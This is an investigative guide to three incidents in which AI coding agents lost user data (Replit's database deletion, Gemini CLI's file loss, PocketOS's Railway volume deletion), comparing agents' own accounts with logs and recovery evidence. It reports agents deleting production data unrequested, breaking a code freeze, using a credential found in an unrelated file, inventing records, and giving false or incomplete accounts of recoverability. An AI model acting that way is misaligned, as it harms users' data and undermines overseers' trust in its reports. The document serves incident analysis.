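Lemkin's posts do not support that order. He complained about invented people in the database on 13 July, four or five days before the deletion. The Register also quotes him as saying, before the deletion, that the agent was covering up "bugs and issues" with fake data and fake reports. If the agent was using invented records to hide anything at that point, it was hiding faults in the app. Lemkin also came back to an empty database, which he would not have done if the agent had covered up the deletion by adding 4,000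 replacement records.

No published post gives the day on which the agent created the 4,000-record database. The Register, citing a video that Lemkin posted on LinkedIn, lists the database among "other errors" without a date. It then quotes him as saying that he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this". In The Register's article, "this" seems to mean inventing people, whereas SaaStr's article connects the eleven warnings with the code freeze. The invented data was thus an earlier problem, and the 4,000 records were most likely part of it.

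Some outlets called the agent's chat messages "logs", which made the story harder to check because the agent's own account of the command looked like a record of it.

News coverage quickly blurred the difference between the agent's account and the recorded evidence. LatestLY wrote that the agent "showed how it did it" and "confirmed" running the command, but the article cites only the agent's messages. Hackaday reported that a database push command had "wiped everything" without attributing the claim to the agent. Someone who found the same command in ten articles might count ten confirmations, even though all of them relied on one set of screenshots.

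The false claim that the data could not be recovered spread in the same way. Hackaday reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, an article about the changes Replit made afterwards, described a deletion "without warning or rollback". By then Lemkin had announced that the rollback had worked. A reader in a similar position who relied on either article might have given up on data they could still recover.

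People used the name "Replit" for both the company and its agent, which added to the confusion. When Lemkin wrote that "Replit assured me" rollback was impossible, he meant the agent, but readers could think the company's support staff had examined the database and found nothing to restore.

### Whether the agent lied or was wrong about its platform

Lemkin wrote that the agent "hid and lied about it". SaaStr's later article puts "lied" in quotation marks in one place and elsewhere says the agent "attempted to conceal the action". To lie, in the ordinary sense, is to say something you believe is false. With a language model, an investigator could at least ask whether the correct information was in its context when it wrote the false statement.

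The available evidence suggests that the agent's claim about rollback was more likely a mistake than a deception. TechTarget quotes Masad's explanation that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Masad had an interest in this explanation, since a badly informed product is less alarming than a deceptive one, but the timing supports it. According to Neon, Replit's rollback originally restored code through Git and did not cover the database until May 2025. A model trained mostly on text from before that date could well have presented the old limitation as current, with far too much confidence.

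Missing documentation explains the second half of the claim, "All database versions are destroyed," less well than the first. A model without the manual might not know whether older versions existed, but the agent described a specific event. It could have supported this statement with a list of the versions or an error from an attempted restore. None of the published screenshots described in the press includes either. The successful rollback makes the claim unfaithful in Yang and colleagues' sense, whether or not the agent had anything like an intention to deceive.

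The agent's first answer, that something had cleared the database since Lemkin's last login, is a better candidate for concealment. If the deletion command and its output were in the model's context when it answered, it left out the most important fact available. If the command had run in an earlier session, or the harness had already shortened that part of the conversation, the answer may have been a fair guess based on an empty table. The headline *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) presents the matter as settled. The full transcript could show which happened, but Lemkin did not publish it.

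Someone trying to restore a database doesn't need to know whether the agent lied or made an honest mistake, because the preview and the rollback test its claim equally well in either case. The distinction does matter when choosing a remedy, because access to documentation can correct an outdated belief about the platform but would not stop an agent from omitting a command that is already in its context.

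### The safeguards Replit announced

In his reply of 20 July, Masad listed several changes. The most important was an automatic separation of development and production databases, which Replit had begun to roll out over the weekend. The company was also working on staging environments, where users could try a new version before it went live, and on a mode in which users could plan and ask questions without the agent changing anything. It would also make the agent search Replit's documentation. Masad promised Lemkin a refund.

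Replit's own announcements confirm several of these measures. According to a post listed by the news aggregator PulseAugur, Replit apps had until then "used a single database for both development and live customer data". Another post introduces Plan Mode, in which the agent can discuss and outline work but does not change the code. In the release notes of 1 August, Replit (2025) announced that the agent had access to the documentation and that a new database screen made it easier to tell development from production. Replit's *August 8, 2025* (2025) lists rollback suggestions among that week's additions. Plushcap's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, a summary of another Replit post, presents the measures as a way to prevent incidents like Lemkin's.

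The separation addresses the deletion most directly, because the protection no longer depends on the agent following instructions. An agent that ignores an instruction can still damage test data, but its ordinary commands no longer reach customers' records. Plan Mode addresses the freeze less effectively. SaaStr's article welcomed it but doubted that it would truly enforce a freeze, since the user has to leave the mode before the agent can do any further work. On 20 July, Lemkin had written that the agent broke a new freeze within seconds of his posting about it.

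The separation also limits what an investigator can learn from the agent's reports about data. According to Replit, the agent's sessions and the published app both use a setting named `DATABASE_URL`, but its value differs between them. In the agent's sessions it points to the development database, so a query there cannot show whether customers' records are intact. A user who suspects a loss has to count the records in the production database itself.

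## Rebuilding the sequence of commands: the Gemini CLI file loss

Lemkin never published his transcript, so outsiders cannot establish which command emptied his database. The commands from another incident that month are public, and the dispute was about what they had done. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI to move some files on his Windows computer on 21 July 2025. The files disappeared, and the agent told him the failure was irreversible. Gupta then published an explanation that Windows had overwritten all but one of the files. He later reported finding them elsewhere on the disk.

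Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* describes Gupta as a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, not a developer. His write-up, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, appeared on 25 July, according to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025). He also reported the problem as issue 4586 in Gemini CLI's public bug tracker and attached the text of the session. Programmers examined his explanation on the forum Hacker News, and the mirror site frontpage preserves their discussion.

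### Three columns

A reconstruction often goes wrong when a guess about one command is treated as fact in explaining the next. A table that separates the agent's statements, the transcript's records and the investigator's inferences makes these guesses easier to spot. It is best to fill in the records first. The agent's statements should keep their original wording, including any "likely" or "it seems". Everything else is inference, including the investigator's interpretation of a blank result.

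Gupta was working in a folder called `claude-code-experiments` on his desktop. He asked the agent to rename it "AI CLI experiments" and move its files to "anuraag_xyz project". In the commands below, `..` means the folder that contains the current one, which here should be the desktop, and `*` matches any file name. The middle column shows what readers quoted or described in the discussion on frontpage.

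| What the agent said | What the transcript records | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| "It seems I can't rename the directory I'm currently in." | Gupta's request to rename the folder; readers quoted no output for the attempt | Windows refused because a running program was using the folder |
| It went on as if the new folder existed | `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, with no error | The command created a folder, though not necessarily on the desktop. Gupta's write-up inferred that it had failed |
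| It expected all files and subfolders to move | `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`; afterwards the working folder held subfolders but no files | The files went to a place that could take all of them |
| It had not expected to find the subfolders still there | Separate commands to move the subfolders | The subfolders followed the files |
| It could see only what was inside the project directory | Output that shows nothing called "anuraag_xyz project" on the desktop | The destination was somewhere else |
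| `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", and the files were in "an unknown location" | A closing message | The whole explanation of the cause |

The middle column has no file count, although `move` normally prints one. Hacker News user fireattack pasted the output of a failed test, which ended with "0 file(s) moved". The first thing to look for in the attached session is the equivalent line for Gupta's wildcard command, which would show how many files Windows moved or whether the command failed.

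### The rename-and-overwrite explanation

Gupta wrote that `mkdir` had "almost certainly failed", so there was no folder to receive the files. When the destination doesn't exist, the Windows `move` command can rename the file to the destination's name. According to Gupta, each file was renamed this way in turn and replaced the one before it.

Suppose a folder called `work` on the desktop contains three files, a, b and c, and the agent wants to move them to a new folder called `dest`. If the explanation were right, the disk would change like this:

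| Command | Left in `work` | On the desktop | Contents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mkdir ..\dest`, which fails | a, b, c | No `dest` | None |
| `move a ..\dest` | b, c | A file called `dest` with the contents of a | None |
| `move b ..\dest` | c | A file called `dest` with the contents of b | a |
| `move c ..\dest` | Nothing | A file called `dest` with the contents of c | a and b |

Of fifty files, forty-nine would be gone. The explanation is persuasive because one small mistake accounts for the empty folder, the missing destination and the apparent lack of errors.

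Windows could produce this result only if the agent moved each file with a separate command and nothing stopped Windows from replacing the earlier file. Microsoft documents that `move` prompts for confirmation before overwriting a file unless the command runs from a batch script, which is a text file of commands. The `/y` option also turns off the prompt, as can the `COPYCMD` setting. An investigator would therefore need to know how the harness started the command and what `COPYCMD` contained.

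Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows command-line tool worked, that AI had helped him analyse and write that part, and that he would like experts to check it. His technical explanation was therefore partly another model's account, although it looked like an independent investigation of the first model's account. The AI Incident Database repeated his main claim, that the move operations "overwrote all but one file".

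### Testing the explanation

The write-up cited Microsoft's page on `move` for what happens when a destination is missing. Several Hacker News users followed the link and couldn't find the behaviour described there, because the page doesn't mention missing destinations. Its only wildcard example moves files to `\second_q\reports\`, where the final backslash marks the destination as a folder.

The command's built-in help is more useful. As reproduced in Essential Books' *move*, it allows a new file name "If you are moving only one file". Computer Hope's *Move command* gives the same condition. This condition supports a rename for `move a ..\dest` but not for `move * ..\dest` with three files in the folder.

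Hacker News users also gave conflicting reports of how `move` behaves in practice. layer8 and Ukv wrote that if several files match and the destination doesn't exist, `move` stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file." llm_nerd wrote that the wildcard command creates the missing folder and moves the files into it. None of them pasted a complete session. fireattack pasted two tests, each using one file. In one, Windows would not move the file to a missing folder whose name ended in a backslash. In the other, it prompted for confirmation before replacing an existing file.

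The reports disagree, but none describes files overwriting one another. Files a, b and c stay in `work` if layer8 and Ukv are right, or all move to a new folder if llm_nerd is right.

The result also depends on the shell, because `move` is a different command in each of the two shells that come with Windows. In Command Prompt, the older shell, it is the command that Microsoft's page describes, while in PowerShell it is another name for `Move-Item`, as tldr's *move* explains. The AI Incident Database calls Gupta's attachment the "full powershell conversation", so he probably opened Gemini CLI from a PowerShell window. But a harness can run the agent's commands in a different shell, so `move` may not have run in PowerShell.

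The subfolders that stayed behind are better evidence. In Command Prompt, `move *` moves files but not folders, which matches what a user called clippyplz saw in the session. PowerShell's `Move-Item *` would normally move the folders too, so the agent's commands probably ran in Command Prompt.

The explanation would fail even in PowerShell. If the folder contained a, b and c but no `dest`, `Move-Item` would normally rename a to `dest` and then report errors for b and c, because it doesn't replace an existing file without `-Force`.

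Anyone with a Windows computer can check this in about a minute. The following commands create three small files in a scratch folder, try the wildcard move, and list both folders:

```
mkdir scratch\work
cd scratch\work
echo a > a
echo b > b
echo c > c
move * "..\dest"
dir
dir ..
```

The test is worth running in both shells, with a fresh scratch folder each time. It would show how `move` behaves on that version of Windows, but not which folder Gemini CLI was using when it ran Gupta's command.

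For that, the state of Gupta's disk is more informative. Using the names from the example, the possible outcomes are:

| What happened | Files left in `work` | `dest` on the desktop |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir` created the folder on the desktop | None | A folder containing a, b and c |
| The folder was missing and each file replaced the last | None | One file with the contents of c |
| The folder was missing and `move` refused | a, b and c | Nothing |
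| `mkdir` created the folder somewhere else | None | Nothing |

In Gupta's session the files had left the working folder, and clippyplz pointed out that the command output showed no file or folder with the new name on the desktop. Of the four outcomes, only the one in which the folder was somewhere else fits both observations. If Windows had repeatedly overwritten one file, the last version should still have been on the desktop.

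The write-up also gave the wrong location for the surviving file. It described Windows as renaming the files "within the original directory", but the `..` in the command points to the parent folder.

The strongest evidence is a later message in issue 4586, in which Gupta wrote that he had found the files "in the C:\ root upon a deeper search", meaning the top level of the main drive. The quotation comes second-hand from a comment by suttontom on frontpage, so anyone citing it should check it against the issue. If it is accurate, the overwriting explanation is wrong, because overwriting would have left at most one file.

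How the files got there is still a matter of inference. Ukv had suggested that `mkdir` worked but `..` led somewhere unexpected, perhaps because Gemini CLI was running its commands through a link to the project folder. This is technically possible because Windows normally works out `..` from the text of a path. If the shell's working folder was `C:\link` and the link led to Gupta's project, `*` would match his files but `..` would mean `C:\`. Nobody in the discussion showed that such a link existed.

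In *Cursor unable to read files and writes code to C:\Users\Vinoj\AppData\Local\Programs\cursor\{project_directory}*, a user reported a similar path error, with Cursor writing code outside the project. A reply said the agent seemed to be using Cursor's installation folder as its starting point instead of the project folder. This parallel isn't evidence of what happened in Gemini CLI.

### The agent's confession

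According to Slashdot, the agent looked for the new folder, couldn't find it, and then wrote its final message. It began, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically," and presented the rest of the message as the result of reviewing the commands.

The commands were in the model's conversation, so it could have reread them. The confession correctly describes a `mkdir` command followed by several `move` commands, which the agent treated as successful. "Gross incompetence" is a judgement, so rereading the log cannot confirm it.

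The claim that `mkdir` "likely failed silently" is a guess. A successful `mkdir` normally prints nothing, so a blank result is better evidence of success than of failure. Ukv objected that the command doesn't fail silently. Another user, gwynforthewyn, wondered whether Gemini CLI's security restrictions had blocked it because `..` led outside the project. The later `move` is evidence against this, because it used the same path and the files did leave the folder.

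The agent also wrote that it had "misinterpreted" the moves as successful. If the files were in C:\, the moves had succeeded, and the agent was mistaken about where the files had gone.

"An unknown location" was the most accurate part of the explanation. It fitted the records, and Gupta's later search supported it. It also differed from the claim in his write-up, because files in an unknown location still exist and their owner should search the disk for them. The confession and the write-up were both based on the assumption that `mkdir` had failed, so it was easy to miss that they gave different accounts of what had happened to the files.

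The agent then undermined its own explanation. It wrote "I have lost your data" and called the failure "irreversible", but the quoted commands don't show that any data was destroyed. In the same message, it said that security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project folder. Failing to find files in one folder, or even on the desktop, is weak evidence that they aren't elsewhere on the disk.

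The supposed limit on searching is also doubtful. As clippyplz noted, the agent kept saying it could work only inside the project directory, yet it had run shell commands aimed at the folder above. The restriction may have applied only to Gemini CLI's own file-reading tools, not the shell. If so, the agent could probably have listed the destination with the same shell it had used to move the files.

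### What one listing would have settled

Immediately after `mkdir`, while every file was still in place, the agent could have run `dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. In Command Prompt, `dir` prints the full path of the folder it lists, so the output would have shown whether the new folder existed and where it was.

If the folder didn't exist, `dir` would have found nothing, and the agent could have stopped before moving any files. If the folder was on the desktop, the agent could have safely continued. If it was at the top of C:\, the output would have shown the wrong location, and the agent could have removed the empty folder and tried again. An exit code of zero from `mkdir` would not have shown whether the folder was on the desktop or at the top of C:\.

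The same habit is useful after every command that changes files. After a move, someone should count the files in both folders and compare the totals with the earlier count. It is safer to copy important files, check the copies, and only then delete the originals. When there are many files, moving one first and checking that it arrived takes a few seconds and limits any damage to that file.

A full path such as `C:\Users\name\Desktop\anuraag_xyz project\` is also safer than one that starts with `..`, because it doesn't depend on the working folder. The final backslash helps too. In fireattack's test, Windows did not move a file to a missing folder when the path ended with a backslash. The backslash alone would not have helped Gupta if the folder did exist in C:\.

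A person should make at least some of these checks in a separate window, because the agent's view of the disk can be wrong. *Antigravity bug* (2026), an unverified report about Google's Antigravity coding tool, describes an agent that announced a successful change and passing tests. Checks made outside the agent found none of the new files on the disk. The agent later said it had mistaken a "shadow filesystem" for the real one, but that explanation is also the agent's own account, and the outside checks established only that the files were missing.

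### What Gupta recovered

Before Gupta's correction, the Hacker News user daxfohl argued that the files "have to be somewhere" and suggested the root folder. daxfohl reasoned that the files had left the working folder and that a move command had no obvious way to delete them. This reasoning was a better basis for action than either of the longer explanations.

When files vanish after a move, searching the whole drive is therefore a sensible first step. In Command Prompt, `dir C:\notes.txt /s /b` prints the full path of every file called `notes.txt` on the C: drive. An earlier listing in the session transcript may contain the names to search for. Searching by name works better than searching for recently changed files, since moving a file within one drive normally keeps its modification date. The folder that received the files usually gets a new date, so recently changed folders are worth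 checking too. None of this requires installing anything on the affected disk.

Gupta's correction, as suttontom quotes it, does not include the number of files or compare them with the folder's earlier contents. It also leaves unclear whether the subfolders were in the same place. Default Windows permissions generally let ordinary users create folders, but not files, directly under C:\, so his files may have been inside a new folder there. That would fit a successful `mkdir`, though a terminal running with administrator rights could have put the files directly under C:\.

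He found the files, so he did not need Gemini CLI's checkpoint feature, which is off by default. He apologised for the alarm and blamed the agent's responses and the later "analysis" by Gemini and Claude for misleading him. He still considered the bug valid, though "not nearly as severe". The AI Incident Database's entry still describes the files as permanently deleted and carries no correction.

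## Getting the hosting provider's records and backups: the PocketOS deletion

Gupta could search his own disk for the missing files, but when an agent deletes data on a hosting provider's servers, the customer sees only what the provider's website displays. The provider holds the rest of the evidence. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, was in this position in April 2026 after an agent deleted the production database of his company, which makes software for car rental businesses. The recent backups appeared to be gone too. Railway, the hosting provider, restored the data about two days later.

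The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it was doing a routine task in staging when it encountered a "credential mismatch", meaning a login detail was not the expected one. It searched for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to delete a Railway volume, the virtual disk that held the production database. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he wrote that he had no idea it could also delete volumes.

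### The date and the garbled details

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote in his X post of Saturday 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and he also placed it one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page agree. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is dated 27 April, when the story was already in the news. The ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) puts Sunday's recovery one day after the incident, apparently counting from Crane's post.

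Nobody has published the exact time of the deletion. Crane wrote on Saturday that more than 30 hours had passed, which puts it before about 6 p.m. on Friday in his time zone. He also wrote that the deletion took nine seconds but did not explain whether he had timed the API call, the gap between two steps in the session, or something else. Railway's log should show when the request arrived and when the API responded.

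Other errors in the coverage could send an investigator to the wrong company or the wrong records. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, and Leib calls it Railway's editor. Cursor is a separate company's product, and Anthropic supplied only the model. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud service, but the request went to Railway, so Amazon would have no log of it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* reports that the agent deleted production code, but Crane lost data.

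When Crane wrote his post, he had been waiting 30 hours for an answer about recovery. His customers were by then working again from an old backup, with large gaps in their data. The OECD's summary, which is labeled "AI generated", instead gives 30 hours as the length of the outage.

### What a request log could confirm

The agent sent the deletion with `curl`, a program that makes web requests from a terminal. The command contained an access token and a single instruction, `volumeDelete`, with the identifier of the volume, which begins with `3d2c42fb`. Crane published the command with the token hidden.

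Railway explained the deletion publicly in a blog post by one of its engineers, Abdelwahab, titled *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The post contains the same command, with the identifier cut off at the same place, so Abdelwahab probably copied it from Crane, which makes it weak confirmation. He also wrote that the API authenticated the request and carried it out, that the token had access to the whole account, and that the volume belonged to production. These statements are more useful, because Railway could check them in its own systems. Railway's log could not show his other claim, that the agent had found the token on the user's machine, so that detail presumably came from Crane.

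After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it and published the reply, which he called a confession. The reply contains claims about the agent's actions and motives, and one claim about recovery.

| What the agent wrote | What could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|
| It deleted a volume through the API | Railway's request log, which should hold the instruction, the volume, the token and the time |
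| It didn't check whether several environments shared the volume | The session transcript; the request log would also contain any earlier query about the volume |
| It didn't read Railway's documentation | The transcript, if it includes every search and page request |
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | Crane's messages in the transcript |
| Its rules banned destructive Git commands unless the user requested them | Cursor's standing instructions and the project's rule files |
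| The deletion was irreversible | Railway's restore, which refuted it |
| It "guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging | No log |
| It was trying to "fix" the credential mismatch | The transcript for the mismatch; no log for the purpose |

The published reply doesn't mention the token. Crane's post describes the search for it but doesn't specify whether that description comes from the session's tool calls or from something else the agent wrote. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised caution because some of the details came from the chatbot itself. Railway's log could identify the token, but only the transcript could show where the agent found it.

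It is also unclear how a task in staging led to the deletion of a production volume. The agent wrote only that it hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. The Hacker News user dpark took this to mean that they did share it, and argued that a token restricted to staging could still have deleted it. If the agent picked up the identifier of a separate production volume, a restricted token would have prevented the deletion. Railway could settle this by checking which services and environments were using the volume on 24 April.

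### The confession as an explanation

Crane presented the agent's reply as "the agent on the record, in writing", and much of the press treated it as a finding. Live Science used a line from it as a headline. Jacobs wrote in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the model had "confessed it guessed, skipped verification, and ran a destructive command unprompted".

There are reasons to take the reply seriously. The agent could probably have reread the command, its instructions and the original task in its context. Railway confirmed the central action. The supposed mistake is also specific. An agent working in staging could easily have assumed that a volume was part of staging, and an investigator can check the transcript for anything that encouraged or contradicted that assumption. A Hacker News user, vidarh, suggested reading such explanations as hints about which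 part of the input triggered the behaviour. Another, mtrifonov, wrote that such explanations match independent analysis more often than chance, but gave no data.

The wording of the agent's reply is a reason to doubt it. The agent first quoted a rule never to guess, written in capitals with an expletive, and then wrote that it had guessed. A model can produce this statement by combining the rule with the bad outcome, whether or not anything like a guess came before the deletion. A user called grey-area raised the same objection to any explanation a model gives after the fact. Researchers have tested how well models explain their own behaviour, but nobody has published a test of this reply.

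The agent also wrote, "I violated every principle I was given," which is an overstatement. It listed four violations, and two of them, guessing and acting without a request, correspond to the rules it quoted. It quoted no rule about the other two, failing to understand the action and failing to read the documentation. The rule on destructive actions covers Git commands, and the deletion was a web request, so the agent extended the rule by analogy, which was sensible.

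The agent's confession leaves out too much to serve as an analysis of the incident. It doesn't explain why a token for managing domains could delete a database, why the API had no delay, or why the backups disappeared with the volume. Crane and Railway identified these problems, and Railway's repairs dealt mainly with the delay and the backups. Investigators can use the confession as a list of things to look up in the transcript. Phrases like "I guessed" here and "panicked" in the Replit case belong in an incident report only as quotations.

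Crane's post is a better source for quoting the passage than Leib's version, which joins sentences that were far apart in the original without marking the gap. A search of the transcript for the whole passage as Leib gives it would fail.

### Three accounts of what was recoverable

Crane had good reason to believe that the recent backups were gone. He quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and Railway's website no longer offered him any. On Saturday he reported that the newest backup he could recover was three months old. He restored from it and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

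Railway's website gave a misleading picture of the backups. Abdelwahab explained that the API call had set off a cascading delete, which removes an item and everything that depends on it. This made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer. In the Replit case, the agent had wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but here the misleading information came from the provider's own software. A record such as an empty list of backups may show only that the system has lost track of the copies.

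Railway also held copies that customers could not see. According to Abdelwahab, the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, even for customers who have not set up their own backups.

It isn't clear which copy Railway used to restore PocketOS's data. Railway's founder and chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the company keeps both user backups and disaster backups and had restored PocketOS's "backups". Abdelwahab described the disaster backups but didn't say that the data came from them. The difference matters to other customers because, if Railway recovered PocketOS's user backups after they had disappeared from the website, a customer who never had user backups might not get its data back.

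At least one customer has assumed otherwise and asked for the same check of disaster backups after accidentally deleting part of a Railway database (docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The request cites Abdelwahab's post as the source for a statement that PocketOS had no backups configured, but that statement is not in the post, and Crane had described volume-level backups.

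Abdelwahab wrote that PocketOS was "back up with all their data", and Crane confirmed the recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that the restore was "apparently in full". Nobody has published when the restored copy was made or how many records it contains. If Railway restored a scheduled backup, Crane could have measured the period of missing data by comparing the newest reservation in the restored database with the last payments that Stripe, his payment processor, handled on Friday.

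His customers had also been using the three-month-old copy since Saturday. Their new bookings would not have been in Railway's copy, so someone would have had to merge the two. Neither company has described how this was done.

### Thirty minutes and two days

Cooper told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, and Crane gave the same figure on Sunday. That figure excludes most of the wait, because Crane had raised the alarm on Friday, within ten minutes of the deletion, in public posts addressed to Cooper and to Railway's head of solutions. Tom's Hardware shows Crane's announcement of the recovery dated Monday, 27 April, while Leib places it on Sunday. A time-zone difference would explain this if Crane posted on Sunday evening in the United States.

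Crane's statements about Cooper's part in the delay are hard to reconcile. In his Saturday post, Crane quotes Cooper's reply that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", then later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. On Sunday, Crane credited Cooper with stepping in "the moment he found out". Cooper may have replied briefly on Friday without learning how serious the loss was, but only the times of the messages could establish this.

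The restore was quick once the right people were involved, so most of the two days were probably spent reaching someone who could authorise or perform it. On Saturday, Crane had suggested that Railway was silent either because the data was gone and the company was working out how to tell him, or because it had no recovery procedure and was trying to create one. The restore ruled out the first explanation. A provider's silence is poor evidence about its backups, so a customer should keep asking until someone with access to the storage gives a definite answer.

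### What to request from a provider

The wording of the request can affect which backups the staff check. A guide from the University of Cambridge separates operational recovery, for everyday events such as an accidental deletion, from disaster recovery, for the loss of a whole system or data store. Customers can often carry out operational recovery themselves, but PocketOS had suffered an accidental deletion that it could not repair with the tools available to customers. A customer in this position should ask specifically about disaster copies, because a support worker who looks only at the ordinary backup page will see the same empty list as the customer.

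| Request | What the answer can settle | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A hold on the deleted volume, its backups and any disaster copies | Whether the provider can still stop a clean-up | Within minutes |
| The time of the deletion and of any scheduled permanent removal | How long the customer has to undo it | In the same message |
| A list of every retained snapshot, including hidden ones, with times and expiry dates | How much recent data a restore would lose | In the same message |
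| The log entry for the deletion, with its operation, target, response, sending program and network address | Whether the request matches the command in the transcript | The same day |
| The token's name, creator, creation date and permissions, and its other requests | Which credential the agent used, and what else it may have changed | The same day |
| The services and environments that used the volume | Whether staging and production shared it | Before anyone rebuilds the project |
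| A restore into a separate service | Whether the copy works and what it contains | As soon as the provider finds a copy |

The customer should note the token's name and then revoke it at once, since the agent or anyone else who has read the file can still use it. The provider should keep the token's history after the revocation. Requests sent with `curl` normally include its name, so the log may distinguish the agent's command from a click on the website. A person can use `curl` too, so the strongest evidence that the agent sent the request is a matching call in its transcript at the same time, once the investigator has converted both timestamps to the same time zone.

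The customer should put these questions in a support ticket marked as a loss of production data, even if they also contact executives publicly. A useful model is the message in which docrocket-mad asked for escalation to engineers, explained what the database was for, reported that a snapshot was safe, and offered the service and project identifiers.

A retained backup may still fail to restore. In mycal2's *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a Railway customer had backups containing the data, but restoring one left the live database empty. He asked staff to restore the backup into the existing service or a new one and to preserve the locked backups. Staff released what they believed was a fix, but his next attempt still produced nothing visible. If he hadn't asked them to preserve the backups, a failed restore could easily have made the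 loss permanent.

### Railway's changes

Railway's main fix, announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) on 1 May, was to delay deletions through the API by 48 hours. Its website already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, a feature Abdelwahab had advertised in an earlier post. A Railway employee told sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, that the API call in the PocketOS case had bypassed this period. Abdelwahab wrote that the company had also delayed the deletion of backups, so they should no longer disappear from view with the volume.

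The delay is about as long as Crane waited for his data. A customer who waits that long for support could lose the chance to undo the deletion, so the first step on Railway is now to look for the undo option.

The change also means that a successful response doesn't prove the volume has been deleted. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported that `volumeDelete` returned "true" while the volume stayed in place. In a similar case, *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), Railway's support bot replied that the volume was scheduled for permanent removal at about 16:35 UTC on 18 August and would remain visible until then. Counting back 48 hours puts the accepted request at about 16:35 on 16 August. If the delay applies, an agent that receives "true" and reports that the data is gone would be wrong for the next two days.

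The delay covers volumes, so it would not help with a loss like docrocket-mad's, where someone deletes data inside a database and the volume survives. Point-in-time recovery, which returns a database to a chosen moment, can help if it was already on. In September 2026, Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) announced commands for managing it from a terminal. Users can check how far back the stored history reaches and restore the database to, for example, its state 30 minutes ago. The restore creates a separate service and leaves the damaged database in place, which also preserves it as evidence.

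Other measures had less to do with the deletion. Cooper promoted a product called Guardrails, but the two restrictions Abdelwahab listed as active concerned public web addresses and network connections, and neither would have blocked `volumeDelete`. Abdelwahab promised to make token permissions clearer but gave no date. He also recommended Railway's official connection for AI tools, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of operations, and claimed that an agent using it could not "go rogue". But an agent with approved tools can still make a damaging change. A user, murphycrews, complained in *Incident Report* that Railway's own agent had overwritten working storage credentials and deployed the change without confirmation. This is a single user's report, and the outcome is unknown.

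### The dispute over blame

Crane blamed Cursor for an agent that ignored its rules, and Railway for instant deletion, poorly placed backups and tokens with excessive permissions. Cooper said a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions and an old part of the API that lacked the usual delay before deletion. Many Hacker News users blamed Crane, who had left the token where an agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway.

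Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab's list contradicts this, because tokens could already be limited to a workspace, a project or one environment. Crane's token had access to the whole account, and Abdelwahab conceded that the creation page had not made the choice obvious. Crane's claim is more accurate about operations, because none of the ordinary tokens on the list is limited to a task such as managing domains.

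The case against Cursor depends partly on whether the agent was in plan mode, which Cursor marketed as read-only until the user approved a plan. Crane wrote that it was, in a later post quoted on Hacker News. If he is right, Cursor's harness failed to block a command that it should have blocked. One commenter accused him of lying, while others said they had seen agents edit files in similar modes. The session's settings might show which mode the agent was in, but that record is missing. Tom's Hardware found no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

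Crane wanted providers to require confirmation, such as typing the volume's name, before a destructive operation. Hacker News users objected that an agent could supply the confirmation itself. One described a safer version in which the API first returns a list of everything it would delete and a code that approves only that deletion. An agent could send back the code too. A delay avoids this problem if the agent can't shorten it, because it gives a person time to notice.

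*Claude deletes a company but it's not really Claude's fault*, an episode of a podcast about backups, put most of the blame on backup design and credentials. This persuasively explains the weekend's disruption, since with a copy from Thursday night at another company, Crane could have restored nearly everything on Friday without waiting for Railway. The deletion itself required an agent that sent a command nobody had requested, a token with permission to carry it out, and an API that acted immediately.

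## Choosing a way to restore the data

PocketOS restored its bookings from a stored copy. Railway's request log could help explain the deletion, but it would not have contained any bookings. This difference matters in most recoveries, because a log can record what an agent destroyed without keeping a copy of it. A backup can restore the data but may not show who deleted it.

Suppose an agent runs `DROP TABLE orders`, which deletes the table of orders from a shop's database, and then overwrites the file `settings.json`. If logging was on, the database log contains the statement, its time and the account that sent it, but none of the orders. Last night's backup contains the orders, and would be the same if an employee had deleted the table. The file is easier to restore, because if the agent read it before overwriting it, the session transcript probably contains the old text. The transcript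 is less likely to contain all the orders, because agents seldom print a whole table.

### Checkpoints in four tools

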